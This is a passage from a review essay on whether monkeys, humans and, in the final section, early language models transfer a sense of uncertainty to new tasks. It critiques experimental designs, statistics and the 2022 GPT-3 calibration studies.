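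This is right about the role of reward, and it leads to a clearer test. To learn what information controls the response, researchers should remove one candidate at a time and check whether subjects still decline sensibly.

Smith and colleagues also cited differences between species. Beran and colleagues had six capuchin monkeys sort patches of pixels as sparse or dense. The capuchins easily used a "middle" response that earned rewards for patches of intermediate density, but hardly used an uncertain response that let them skip the same patches. The team then raised the penalty for an error to 90 seconds, in a task where a correct trial took about three. A capuchin that guessed on a fifty-fifty patch now lost 45 seconds on average, enough time for about fifteen easy trials. Five of the six still made essentially no use of the uncertain response. Smith and colleagues suspect that the sixth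 had learned from switching between the two tasks that the responses were interchangeable, which would be a kind of transfer, but not a transfer of uncertainty.

They argue that if declining were only a matter of reward, an animal that learns so readily from rewards should have learned to decline. But the middle response earned a reward directly, while the uncertain response only avoided a penalty, which an animal may find much harder to learn about. Jozefowiez and colleagues raise a different objection, writing about pigeons, which also tend to fail such tests. They say a difference between species shows that the animals use different information, but not that the successful species uses information about its own mind.

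The philosopher Peter Carruthers took a view between the two positions, proposing that some animals have a gatekeeper that acts when two plans are almost equally strong. It stops the animal from carrying out the slightly stronger plan and makes it look for more information instead. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) replied in *Metacognition is prior* that a mechanism that checks the output of other thinking before letting it through is already metacognitive.

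A gatekeeper of this kind would explain immediate transfer well, since plans can be close in strength on any task. Whether it counts as metacognition depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers accepts the criticism of simple associative accounts. But he distinguishes executive control, in which an animal regulates its own thinking, from metarepresentation, in which it represents its own mental states as mental states. Success on a new task could be evidence of executive control, but it would not show that the animal has any concept of being unsure.

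### Four tasks in one session

Smith's group now thought a reward account should be unable to explain transfer between qualitatively different tasks, and had begun to build experiments around such transfer.

Smith, Redford and colleagues responded to the objection that animals always learn to decline within a single type of task and may just be avoiding its unpleasant stimuli. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking* (2010), they mixed four types of task at random from trial to trial and offered the same uncertain response in all four. Four of the five monkeys used it adaptively. Smith and colleagues concluded that the signal behind the response is general.

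Because the four tasks are mixed at random, a monkey can't rely on one rule for a whole session. But it could still learn a rule for each task and choose among them by what is on the screen. The result shows that a monkey can use one response across several tasks at the same time. It is weaker evidence that the monkey could use that response on a task for which it had no rule, which is what a transfer test measures. Hesitation and response competition would also work as cues on all four tasks.

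### New tasks with delayed and reordered feedback

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, came closer to a transfer test by moving monkeys and human volunteers through a series of different tasks. A monkey that had learned to judge whether a patch of pixels was sparse or dense might go on to judge whether a line was short or long, or whether an ellipse was round or flat. Some of the new tasks could not be solved by judging pixel brightness or density.

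The subjects also got feedback only in a rearranged summary after each block of trials, as in the 2006 study by Smith's group. Both species still declined the hardest trials. Couchman and colleagues took this as evidence for a higher-level process that monitors decisions, though they added that it need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness.

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, found that a simple model of learning from reward accounts for the key findings from this design, even though the design appears to prevent reward history from guiding responses. Such a model can succeed because of how feedback was given. Le Pelley says the monkeys saw the most difficult trials only under deferred feedback, which does not rule out ordinary feedback on easier ones. In the 2006 study, the monkey that succeeded had brief periods of trial-by-trial feedback on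 the easiest stimuli each time he started a new version of the task.

An invented example shows how much an animal could gain from that. Suppose a new task has ten line lengths, of which 1 to 5 are "short" and 6 to 10 are "long", and the monkey gets immediate feedback only on lengths 1 and 10. It learns to answer "short" to length 1 with a strength of 1.0, and this strength falls by a fifth with each step away from length 1. The "long" response follows the same pattern starting from length 10. The decline response has a fixed strength of 0.5, carried over from earlier tasks.

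| Line length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the better answer | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strongest response | short | short | short | short | decline | decline | long | long | long | long |

This monkey declines exactly the two lengths nearest the boundary, from the first trial on which it sees them and without any feedback on them. It has brought only a general liking for the decline symbol from the earlier tasks and has learned everything else from the easy trials of the new task.

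The same reasoning weakens the most striking result of the 2006 study, in which the monkey declined a density he usually got right as often as one he usually got wrong. Smith and colleagues explain that he put the boundary between sparse and dense at the ninth of 26 densities, instead of between the thirteenth and fourteenth, and declined most around his own boundary. But a model like the one above can produce the same pattern. If "dense" spreads further than "sparse", the point where the two strengths are equal moves towards the sparse end, and the densities the model declines most shift with it. Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which a weak but constant tendency to decline prevails wherever the tendencies to answer are also weak.

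The model requires the difficult stimuli to lie in the middle of a scale, as far as possible from the stimuli that the monkey knows well. Patches that range from sparse to dense, lines from short to long, and ellipses from round to flat all meet this requirement. Remembering a photograph does not, because it has no easy ends from which strength could spread to the hard cases. In this respect, Kornell's smaller, earlier study is a harder test of the reward account than the later study with deferred feedback. The later study would have been stronger evidence if it had also moved the monkeys from a perception task to a memory task.

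### Changing how well the monkey remembers

Templer and Hampton asked a narrower question in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness across multiple generalization tests* (2012). Templer (2009) describes the method in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. Six monkeys watched an experimenter hide a favourite food in one of four places, then had to choose the right place after a delay long enough for them to forget on some trials. On some trials, a monkey could decline the test and receive a guaranteed but less attractive food.

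The monkeys were significantly more accurate when they could decline than when they could not. Templer then changed the conditions in three ways, two that weakened memory and one that strengthened it. The monkeys used the decline response appropriately in all three.

Including one change that made the test harder and one that made it easier helped distinguish a monkey that knew its memory was poor from one that was wary of anything unusual. A wary monkey might decline more after either change. Templer made the test easier by shortening the delay without warning, so the monkey could not have expected a short wait and studied the hiding place less carefully. The small number of training trials also gave the monkeys less chance to learn which conditions brought little reward.

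Two public cues remained. Both the monkey and an observer could tell how long the delay was, as in Hampton's earlier experiment. The decline option was also present at the same time as the hiding places, so response competition was possible.

A physical test of location may also give the animal a bodily cue. Hampton's review describes experiments by Hunter in which animals solved a delayed test by keeping their bodies turned towards the correct door. If a monkey did the same here, it could use its posture to judge whether it still had an answer. The tests with six animals are therefore good evidence that declining depends on how well the monkey can do the memory task at that moment, but weaker evidence that it consults the memory itself. Since the primary task never changed, they do not show whether the same response would work for perception.

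### Betting before the test

Morgan, Kornell and colleagues removed both hesitation and response competition in *Retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments in rhesus macaques* (2014). Their two monkeys had already learned to bet on answers they had just given, and both successfully transferred this betting to a new memory task.

The team then had the monkeys bet before the test, so they had to predict how well they would do. One monkey bet sensibly straight away, but the other did so only after the researchers eliminated a response bias, a tendency to prefer one betting option regardless of what it knew.

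The first monkey's result is hard to explain by a rule such as "bet low after a slow answer", because the monkey bet before answering. There were also no test options on the screen to compete with the bet. The monkey must have used information that was available both before and after the test, and the strength of its memory is an obvious candidate. The second monkey's result is less clear, because that monkey had more experience with the new arrangement before its bets became useful and could have learned a new cue in that time.

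A monkey that bets before the test may still rely on public cues. Hampton points out that it may learn that it makes errors when inattentive, a state it could recognize from its posture or general level of arousal. This cue would be available before the test and would transfer to any task that needs attention. He considered this explanation unlikely for his own 2001 study because the monkeys also declined the test when he showed no picture, so the missing picture itself would have had to make them inattentive. A similar control would strengthen experiments in which monkeys bet before the test.

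### Which explanations each design removed

The table compares how the four experiments dealt with explanations that don't require a private signal. "Weakened" means the design made an explanation less plausible but didn't rule it out.

| Experiment | Cues tied to particular stimuli | Rewards learned on the new task | Hesitation over the test | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (2010), four mixed tasks | Weakened | Open | Open | Open |
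| Couchman and colleagues (2010), successive tasks | Removed | Weakened | Open | Open |
| Templer (2009) and the 2012 article, changed memory | Weakened | Weakened | Open | Open |
| Morgan and colleagues (2014), bets before the test | Removed | Open | Removed | Removed |

Neither hesitation nor response competition can be the single public cue behind all four results, because neither explains bets placed before the test. A sceptic would need a cue like general attentiveness, or would have to accept that different monkeys used different cues in different experiments. Both explanations are possible, but they are less simple than the rule about slow answers that once seemed enough.

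The evidence for a general sense of uncertainty also has a gap. Morgan's monkeys bet at different times, but always about memory. Couchman's and Kornell's experiments changed the task most, from one perceptual task to another and from perception to memory respectively, but the monkeys could use their own hesitation as a cue. Combining a change of task with a bet made before the answer is awkward because a monkey has nothing to be unsure about before it sees, for example, two circles. The experimenter must show the circles briefly, remove them, and ask for the bet before offering the answers. Brown's series of six experiments, which began with twelve monkeys, was a larger attempt to find out whether the response itself would transfer between perception and memory.

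## Transfer that improved with practice, and tests for a shared ability, 2015 to 2022

Brown predicted that if a private signal such as uncertainty controlled the decline response, the monkeys would use the response sensibly straight away on both new perceptual tasks and memory tests. If they relied on public cues, they would fail on both. Instead, the monkeys transferred the response poorly at first and better after several rounds of practice. Brown, Templer and Hampton published the experiments in 2017 as *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*, but the figures below come from Brown's thesis.

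### One response in five new settings

The monkeys first practised the decline response on the circle task for at least 20 sessions. To pass, a monkey had to decline at least 30 percentage points more often at the hardest level than at the easiest, averaged over five sessions. If a monkey did not use the response sensibly, Brown lengthened the wait after an error, in some cases to four minutes.

The eight monkeys that passed could then use the response in five new settings, in the same order for each monkey. In the first three, they had to pick a square of a certain shade of grey, then a circle with a gap of a certain length, then a disc of dots turned to a certain angle. The fourth was a memory task called delayed matching to sample. The monkey touched a clip-art picture, waited 0.2 to 48 seconds, and then had to find the picture among four. The same four pictures appeared on every trial,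 so nothing on the test screen showed whether a trial was hard. The fifth used the same memory task, but the monkey had to accept or decline the test after the wait, before the four pictures appeared.

Before each transfer test, the monkeys learned the new task without the decline response, and Brown checked that they still declined hard trials on an older task. After the test, the monkeys practised declining on the new task until they reached the 30-point criterion there too. By the time of the rotation test, every monkey had learned to decline sensibly on three perceptual tasks.

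The table gives results from the first session in each new setting, except for the size task. The size task figures come from the session in which each monkey passed, which guarantees a strong effect.

| Task | Monkeys | Effect of difficulty on declining | Declining, hardest v easiest level | Standardized difference | Accuracy, chosen v forced tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (end of training) | 8 | F = 17.80, p < .01 | t = 6.25, p < .01 | 2.2 | p < .05 |
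| Brightness | 8 | F = 3.26, p = .08 | t = 1.72, p = .13 | 0.6 | p = .09 |
| Arc length | 7 | F = 4.59, p = .06 | t = 2.50, p < .05 | 0.9 | p = .22 |
| Rotation | 7 | F = 5.93, p < .05 | t = 2.81, p < .05 | 1.1 | p < .05 |
| Delayed matching | 7 | F = 23.94, p < .01 | t = 7.77, p < .01 | 2.9 | p = .06 |
| Delayed matching, choice before test | 6 | F = 6.59, p < .01 | t = 2.42, p = .06 | 1.0 | p = .12 |

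The standardized difference is the average gap between how often monkeys declined at the hardest and easiest levels, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across monkeys. It equals t divided by the square root of the number of monkeys. Unlike a p-value, it does not get weaker just because fewer animals took part.

### A threshold problem on the early tests

On the brightness task, the monkeys declined 69 percent of the trials that allowed it, up from 40 percent at the end of training on size. The two monkeys that declined every such trial explain only part of this rise, since the other six still declined about 59 percent on average. Five of those six declined more often at the hardest level than at the easiest. When Brown left out the two that always declined, the relation between difficulty and declining was significant (p < .05). Excluding animals after seeing their results is risky,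 though these two animals' results were uninterpretable in any case. Most of the others seem to have had a usable sense of difficulty but a threshold for declining that was too cautious for the new task.

One of the two left the study before the arc-length test because he took too long to complete trials, so some of the improvement from brightness to arc length comes from his absence. Another monkey then declined every arc-length trial, and Brown tried to correct his threshold by changing how many times he had to touch the screen to get the sure pellet. The number doubled for later sessions if he declined more than 70 percent of trials in a session, and halved if he declined fewer than 30 percent. A different monkey declined every trial in the rotation test, and Brown adjusted his number of touches in the same way before the memory tests. After both adjustments, no monkey declined every trial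 of delayed matching.

This method can distinguish a bad threshold from a missing signal, but it also means the monkeys did not achieve all of the later improvement by themselves.

Brown calls rotation the first task with robust transfer, but its standardized difference of 1.1 was only slightly larger than the 0.9 for arc length, which suggests a more gradual change. In the last test, the monkeys chose before seeing the pictures. Transfer there was weaker than in the other memory test, as Brown says, but with a standardized difference of 1.0 it was about as strong as for rotation. The comparison of the hardest and easiest levels would also have reached significance with a seventh monkey and the same standardized difference.

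### Why the monkeys may have improved

Brown offers three explanations for the improvement. The monkeys may have become more expert with the decline response through more time and trials. The response may have taken on a broader meaning for them because they had to use it on several kinds of problem. Or seeing the thumbs-down symbol in an unfamiliar setting may have startled them at first, leading them to overuse it until the surprise wore off.

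Surprise would mainly affect the threshold for declining. A startled monkey declines too often on all trials but may still rank them correctly, which is roughly what happened with brightness. If declining took on a broader meaning, the cue the monkey uses would change instead. Brown suggests that monkeys notice the appearance of the stimuli more readily than a faint internal signal, so they rely on appearance to decide when to decline as long as there is only one task. With each further task, the monkey has more appearances to memorize, and a signal that works on all the tasks becomes more useful.

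This account fits the results because it predicts weak transfer at first and stronger transfer later, including to memory. But Brown proposed it after seeing the results, and it is hard to say which results would have counted against it. Early failure could mean that the private signal was still too faint to control the response, and later success could mean that it had become strong enough to do so. The original prediction, that a private cue would produce immediate transfer, was easier to refute, and the group as a whole did not show immediate transfer on the brightness task.

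The experiments could not distinguish between the explanations, as Brown acknowledges in the case of practice. All the monkeys took the tasks in the same order, so the response may simply transfer easily to rotation. A comparison group could have spent the same number of sessions on the size task alone before moving to rotation. If those monkeys had transferred the response as well as the others, the variety of tasks would not have mattered. If they had declined everything, as some monkeys did with brightness, variety or familiarity with new settings would be the better explanation.

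### What the average of a first session can hide

The monkeys accumulated feedback even within a first session. They found out whether they were right on the 60 trials where they had to answer and on every test they chose to take.

A monkey that learns when to decline during the first session can appear to have transferred the skill. Suppose the session offers the decline response 24 times at each of the five levels, and a monkey that does not know when to decline does so on half of the first eight trials at each level. By then it has learned that it rarely earns a reward on the hardest trials. On the remaining 16 trials at each level, it declines 20 percent of the time at the easiest level and 80 percent at the hardest. Over the whole session, it declines 30 percent of the easiest trials and 70 percent of the hardest. This 40-point gap would satisfy the criterion Brown used in training,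 although the monkey transferred nothing.

A monkey new to the response is unlikely to learn this quickly, because the original training took at least 20 sessions. Fast learning is more plausible after three or four tasks, because monkeys can learn to learn, as Harlow's did. The monkeys may therefore have improved over Brown's tests because they became faster at learning when to decline, not because they carried over a better sense of doubt. Pooling the first few trials at each level from all the monkeys would help distinguish these explanations, though the estimate would be rough with seven animals.

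### The length of the wait as a cue

The memory tests gave the strongest result in the series, which is surprising because they had the least in common with the earlier tasks. Brown takes this as a sign that the cue was internal. Every test showed the same four pictures, so the monkeys could not have been reacting to which pictures were on the screen. Response competition is also a less likely explanation than in the earlier studies by other teams, because Brown's monkeys had to touch a tick symbol to accept a test before they could choose an answer. The decline symbol therefore competed with the tick and not directly with the answers.

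However, the length of the wait affected the monkeys' declining more than their accuracy. On the perceptual tasks, difficulty had a very strong effect on accuracy, with F between 24 and 62. In the first memory test, the wait had a much weaker effect on accuracy (F = 3.12), yet its effect on declining was the strongest of all. Monkeys that declined simply because the waits were long would produce this pattern. But the monkeys may also have been responding to a fading memory, because their sense of it could change more smoothly than their scores, which depend on right and wrong answers, some of them lucky.

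Brown notes that the wait could be a public cue but thinks it unlikely to explain rapid transfer, because the perceptual tasks had no such wait. This argument is fair for the first memory test, but the monkeys had already completed at least 20 sessions of matching with long and short waits, so they could have learned which waits tended to end without food. Six of the original twelve monkeys had also used a decline response before, in Templer's experiments with hidden food, so at least one and possibly as many as six of the seven monkeys in the memory test had already practised declining when a memory was poor.

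The argument does not work for the second memory test. By then the monkeys had practised declining on the same task until they reached the criterion, so the wait had become a familiar cue. The test shows that the monkeys could decline before seeing the pictures, so hesitation over the answers cannot explain why they declined. It does not show transfer to a new kind of problem. A few trials with no sample picture, like those in Hampton's 2001 study, would have shown whether the monkeys relied on their memory or on the length of the wait.

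Brown concludes that the results are "provisional evidence" that rhesus monkeys may be able to use a private, domain-general cue such as uncertainty. Brown does not rule out that the monkeys instead relied on a public cue common to all the tasks, such as hesitation.

### Declining when the order of events is unclear

In a later experiment at Hampton's laboratory, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys a sequence of five photographs drawn from a set of 6,000. Two of the five then reappeared, and the monkey had to touch the one that had come earlier. The test was harder when fewer pictures had come between the two, rather than when the wait was longer. The monkeys had already learned this order task, but before they could decline trials in it, they had to show again that they declined hard trials in delayed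 matching.

Accuracy rose with the number of pictures between the two in the list (F = 43.97), and the monkeys declined more often when the two were close together (F = 11.06). They were also more accurate on chosen than on forced tests (p < .01). Nothing on the screen showed how far apart the pictures had been, so a monkey could know this only by remembering the list. That makes the spacing a much less convenient cue than a long wait.

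Templer and colleagues checked two other explanations, one of which was that the monkeys declined when their memory of a picture was weak, without judging order. If so, they should have declined more often for pictures from the early part of the list, which they remembered poorly. The team found no reliable difference between early and late pairs, although one of the three comparisons came close to significance (p = .051).

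The other explanation is that the monkeys declined when they hesitated. They took 1,565 milliseconds on average to choose the decline symbol and 1,367 to choose the tick, as expected if slowness led them to decline. But the number of pictures in between had no detectable effect on these times, and Templer and colleagues conclude that response time cannot have controlled declining. This seems too strong, because their analysis separated accepted from declined trials. If a monkey declined whenever it had hesitated for longer than a certain time, its slow trials would be among the declined ones at every spacing, and its quick trials among the accepted ones. Spacing would then change the number of trials in each group much more than the average time within each group. With only six monkeys, a small remaining difference could easily go undetected.

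Templer and colleagues propose instead that the monkeys are slow to decline because they check their memory first, and establishing that there is no memory takes longer than finding one. The response times alone do not show which explanation is right.

The experiment shows that monkeys can sensibly decline not only tests of whether they remember a single picture, but also tests of how two remembered pictures relate. It was designed more to find out what monkeys can monitor than how quickly a response transfers, so it adds little evidence on the speed of transfer.

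### Bets that follow the look of a picture

A signal that is common to many tasks may still mislead, as Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon showed in *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys* (2017). Their monkeys did a matching-to-sample task with pictures that varied in how easy they were to see, and bet on their answers. The monkeys bet more confidently when the pictures were easier to see, even where this made no difference to accuracy. In a 2019 follow-up, Ferrigno et al. argue that humans, too, often judge their memory by how salient a stimulus is instead of consulting the memory itself.

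This matters for transfer because ease of seeing is a cue that almost any visual task provides. A monkey that had learned to bet high on clear pictures would bet well from the first day of any new task in which clear pictures also led to right answers, and badly on a task in which they did not. The illusion could be an example of this. Ease of seeing had usually predicted success in perceptual tasks, and the monkeys may have applied it to a memory task in which it no longer did. The experiment does not establish where the habit came from, but since ease of seeing did not predict accuracy in the test itself, its influence must have come from something outside the test.

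The result also counts against the idea that bets directly reflect the strength of a memory. If they did, a clearer picture should raise the bet only by improving the memory, which should also raise accuracy. Monkeys, like people, more likely infer how well they will do from whatever signs are available. These may include both private and public signs, which agree on many tasks.

### Does skill on one task go with skill on another?

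Researchers who study people usually test for a general monitoring ability by comparing people across tasks, not by testing transfer. They give each person several tasks and measure how well the person's confidence tracks accuracy on each. If a single ability monitors all kinds of thinking, people whose confidence tracks accuracy well on one task should show the same skill on the others.

Testing for a shared ability requires a measure that does not change with accuracy, because otherwise people who are better at both tasks would appear to monitor their performance better on both. Recent studies use metacognitive efficiency, written meta-d′/d′. In this ratio, d′ measures how well a subject tells the two alternatives apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the subject's pattern of confidence if confidence were based on all the evidence behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means that confidence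 distinguishes right from wrong answers as well as d′ predicts, and a ratio of 0 means that confidence carries no information about whether the answers are right.

*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to four macaques. In the perceptual task, a monkey chose which of two pictures had the higher resolution or, for some animals, the lower. In the memory task, it watched a four-second video clip and then chose which of two frames had come earlier. The monkey then bet on its answer by waiting. To receive water for a right answer, it had to keep its hand on the screen for an unpredictable time, between 5.25 and 11.25 seconds. It could give up at any moment, so the time it was willing to wait served as a measure of its confidence.

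All four monkeys had efficiencies above zero on both tasks. But their daily scores on the two tasks were not significantly correlated (r = 0.11, p = .32), whereas their daily accuracies were (r = 0.27, p = .015). Different monkeys' scores on the same task were also more alike than one monkey's scores on the two tasks. Cai and colleagues conclude that metacognition in macaques is highly specific to each domain.

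The data do not support such a strong conclusion. The correlation rests on 80 pairs of scores, 20 from each of four monkeys. Each monkey did one task for 20 days and then the other for 20 days, so the two scores in a pair came from days that were weeks apart. Even if one faculty serves both tasks, there is no reason to expect a good day for monitoring memory to match a good day for monitoring perception weeks later. Only lasting differences between the monkeys could produce a correlation, and four monkeys are far too few to show one, because with four pairs of scores a correlation must exceed 0.95 to reach the usual level of significance.

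Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, had enough subjects to look for lasting differences. They tested 181 young adults, mostly students, with 40 questions on each of four tasks:

- remembering which of two words had earlier gone with a given word;
- answering general-knowledge questions;
- judging which of two circles held more dots;
- a working-memory task, in which people saw a string such as 7A5N2 and had to pick the sum of its numbers followed by its letters (here 14AN).

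Every question had two possible answers, and after answering, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Earlier studies had often compared tasks with different formats, which can hide a relation between them, and had tested between 23 and 52 people each. With 40 people, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 is slightly below one half, so many of the null results may have missed a real correlation.

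Five of the six correlations in efficiency were clearly above zero. All six ranged from 0.28, between word pairs and dots, to 0.69, between general knowledge and dots. The interval for the 0.28 correlation ran from −0.03 to 0.60, so efficiency on those two tasks may well be related too. Squaring the correlations gives 7 to 48 percent shared variance. Mazancieux and colleagues interpreted this as a mixture of general and task-specific processes.

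The result depends on how they analysed the data. They used a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's efficiency and the correlations together and gives less weight to people whose 40 answers give little information. When they calculated each person's efficiency separately and correlated the scores in the ordinary way, only two of the six correlations were significant, at 0.21 and 0.25. They had preregistered an analysis based on the AUROC but changed it after collecting the data, because the AUROC depends on accuracy, which differed a great deal between the tasks. Their reason is good, and in their simulations the hierarchical model recovered the true correlations better when there were few trials. Still, because they chose this analysis afterwards, the result needs a replication with more trials per task, which they also recommend.

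People's average confidence was also correlated across tasks, at 0.19 to 0.39. This concerns the threshold, not the signal. People who were more confident about dots tended to be more confident about French geography, whether or not they were right.

The two tasks with the highest correlation also suggest what the shared ability might be. Mazancieux and colleagues point out that anyone can see that two circles with similar numbers of dots are hard to compare, and that people largely agree on which general-knowledge questions are obscure. Few would agree on which word pairs are hard to remember. The shared ability may therefore partly consist of judging how hard a problem looks, mainly from cues available to everyone.

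### Why transfer and shared skill can come apart

The monkeys of Cai and colleagues used the waiting bet sensibly on both the perceptual and the memory task, but their efficiency on one did not predict their efficiency on the other. These results seem to conflict. Before the main experiment, the monkeys had learned the two tasks separately, with brief touches and no bets. They had learned to hold the screen only with an easy choice between a white and a yellow rectangle. When the tasks were combined with the waiting bet, waiting time predicted correct answers about equally well on both. Cai and colleagues describe this as successful generalization in the same article in which they call metacognition domain-specific.

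The two findings are compatible because transfer depends on whether a signal from the new task can drive the old response at all, whereas correlation depends on whether individuals differ in the same way on both tasks.

Suppose perception and memory each have their own monitor, and both monitors rate likely success on the same scale, which controls how long the monkey waits. A monkey that has learned to give up when the rating is low can do so on either task from the first day. But a monkey with a good monitor for perception may have a poor one for memory, or the reverse. If the quality of the two monitors is unrelated across monkeys, monitoring skill on the two tasks will be uncorrelated even though the response transfers fully.

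Skills can also correlate across tasks without transferring between them. Pupils who are good at French tend to be good at German, because both reward diligence and a good memory for words, but knowing French does not enable anyone to speak German. Attentive monkeys might similarly become good at declining on every task they practise, yet have to learn each one from the beginning and so fail a transfer test.

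A simple model makes the second half of this more precise. Let a subject's measured efficiency on a task be the sum of a general part G, a part S that belongs to that task alone, and measurement noise N. If these are independent, and S and N vary equally on both tasks, the correlation between the two scores is

var(G) / (var(G) + var(S) + var(N)).

The average level of efficiency does not appear in this formula. If every monkey bet very well on both tasks, but all were equally good, var(G) would be zero and so would the correlation. Noise also lowers the correlation. With variances of 0.02 for G, 0.02 for S and 0.06 for N, the true correlation between the skills is 0.5, but the measured one is 0.2.

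Noise of this size is realistic. Mazancieux and colleagues estimated the correlation between the general knowledge and dots tasks at 0.69 with the hierarchical model and 0.21 with the separate scores. If noise explains the whole difference and affects both tasks equally, only about 30 percent of the variation in the separate scores reflects real differences between people. Daily scores from roughly a hundred trials per monkey are probably not much more reliable.

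Brown's results therefore do not conflict with those of Cai and colleagues. Brown's monkeys could transfer a response from circles to remembered pictures, which would be possible with one monitoring process or with several that share an output. Neither team tested enough animals to show whether a monkey that judges its perception well also judges its memory well. Brown did not measure this, although testing the same animals on five tasks would have suited the question with a larger group.

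The waiting bet provides some evidence about the shared signal. The monkeys' waiting times did not correlate with their response times, in a task where slow answers were somewhat more often wrong. If the monkeys had used their own slowness as the common cue, the two times should have correlated. A monkey may still wait longer simply because it expects water, as the reward accounts propose, but it must then form that expectation on each trial from something other than its response speed.

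### How reviewers have judged the evidence

Hampton, who supervised Brown's thesis, concluded in 2019 that the processes behind monkeys' metacognition are flexible and do not depend only on information specific to one type of test. Brown's results fit this conclusion and Hampton's qualification that monkeys generalize "at least weakly". As a group, the monkeys failed the brightness test by Brown's main measure, fell just short of passing the arc length test, and passed the next three.

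Cai and colleagues describe the same work with more confidence, citing it and the betting study by Kornell and colleagues as showing that monkeys can use domain-general signals to monitor what they know. Brown had called the evidence provisional, and Cai and colleagues leave out the possibility of a shared public cue when they cite it.

In their 2024 review, Subias and colleagues make the narrower claim that strong evidence shows rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some memories. They count Brown's work among the generalization tests that confirm this. They mention monkeys that declined more often after longer waits, but this is the part of Brown's results most open to the objection about public cues. Tests in which nothing visible marked the hard trials, such as Hampton's trials without a sample and the order task, give better support for memory monitoring. Reviewers still depend mainly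 on Brown's seven monkeys and Kornell's two for evidence of a sense of uncertainty that spans perception and memory.

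## The first transfer tests of confidence in language models, 2022

In 2022 two teams tested whether language models that had learned to give confidence estimates on some questions could still give useful ones on questions of another kind. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on addition and subtraction and tested it on other arithmetic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models built by Anthropic on trivia and tested them on reading, arithmetic, programming and word problems. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are no guide to current systems.

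Language models avoid one difficulty of the monkey experiments, because a researcher can stop training a model before testing it. The model then gets no feedback on its answers, so every test question meets the standard of first-trial transfer. As in the monkey work, only the use of confidence on the tasks was new, since the models had already learned from large amounts of text how to attempt such questions.

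### Where a model's confidence can be found

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a question has options A to D and the model gives B a probability of 0.8, researchers can take 0.8 as its confidence in B. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) call this implicit confidence, as opposed to the explicit confidence that a model writes out.

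Token probabilities measure confidence less well on open questions, because one answer can take many forms. A model may always identify George Washington as the first American president but divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". The problem is worse when many answers are right. Asked for a prime number below 100, a model that chose evenly among all 25 would give each a probability of 4 percent, although every answer would be correct. Researchers can avoid this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and measuring the probability it assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(True).

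Another method is to add an output to the model and train it to estimate the chance of a right answer. P(IK) comes from such an output. A model can also state its confidence in its text, by writing "61%" or "medium" after an answer.

Researchers have not agreed which of these signals is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the ranking can change with the comparison method, even when the answers are the same. If one kind of signal transfers, or fails to, the others may not do the same.

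### GPT-3 states its confidence on new arithmetic

Lin and colleagues built a set of 21 arithmetic tasks and divided them into types by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. Their training set, Add-subtract, had about a hundred types of question involving addition, subtraction, rounding or number sequences, with 100 questions of each type. GPT-3 first answered them all. The team used the percentage it got right on each type as the target confidence for every question of that type. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained it further on these examples, to write this percentage after its answer.

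In a second version, GPT-3 wrote one of five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points of confidence. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 learned what the names meant through training, as the monkeys did with the thumbs-down symbol.

The team used two test sets. Multiply-divide contained multiplication, division, remainders, percentages and fractions, on which GPT-3 did even worse than on the training set. Multi-answer contained questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 did much better on these, with a median accuracy of 65 percent across question types, against 21 percent in training. To be well calibrated on them, it had to state higher confidence than it usually had in training.

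The table gives two scores as percentages, and lower is better for both. The squared error is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calibration error is an ECE with the same number of answers in each group.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
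|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated word, after training | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "true", after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| One constant fitted to the training set | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Regression on surface features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

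Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalized reasonably well to both test sets. This is fair for Multi-answer, where stated confidence clearly beat every alternative. But on Multiply-divide it did no better than a constant, and the plain probability of the answer, with no training, had the lowest squared error.

The constant baseline is also weaker than it looks, because the team fitted it to the training set. If a model is right on a share p of the questions and always gives confidence c, its squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − c)². The baseline's calibration error is the gap between p and c, so its scores imply that GPT-3 was right on about 57 percent of Multi-answer questions, 18 percent of Multiply-divide questions and 26 percent of the training questions. A constant forecast equal to GPT-3's accuracy on each test set would score 24.5 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide.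 GPT-3's stated numbers scored slightly better on Multi-answer, at 22.0, and slightly worse on Multiply-divide, at 15.5.

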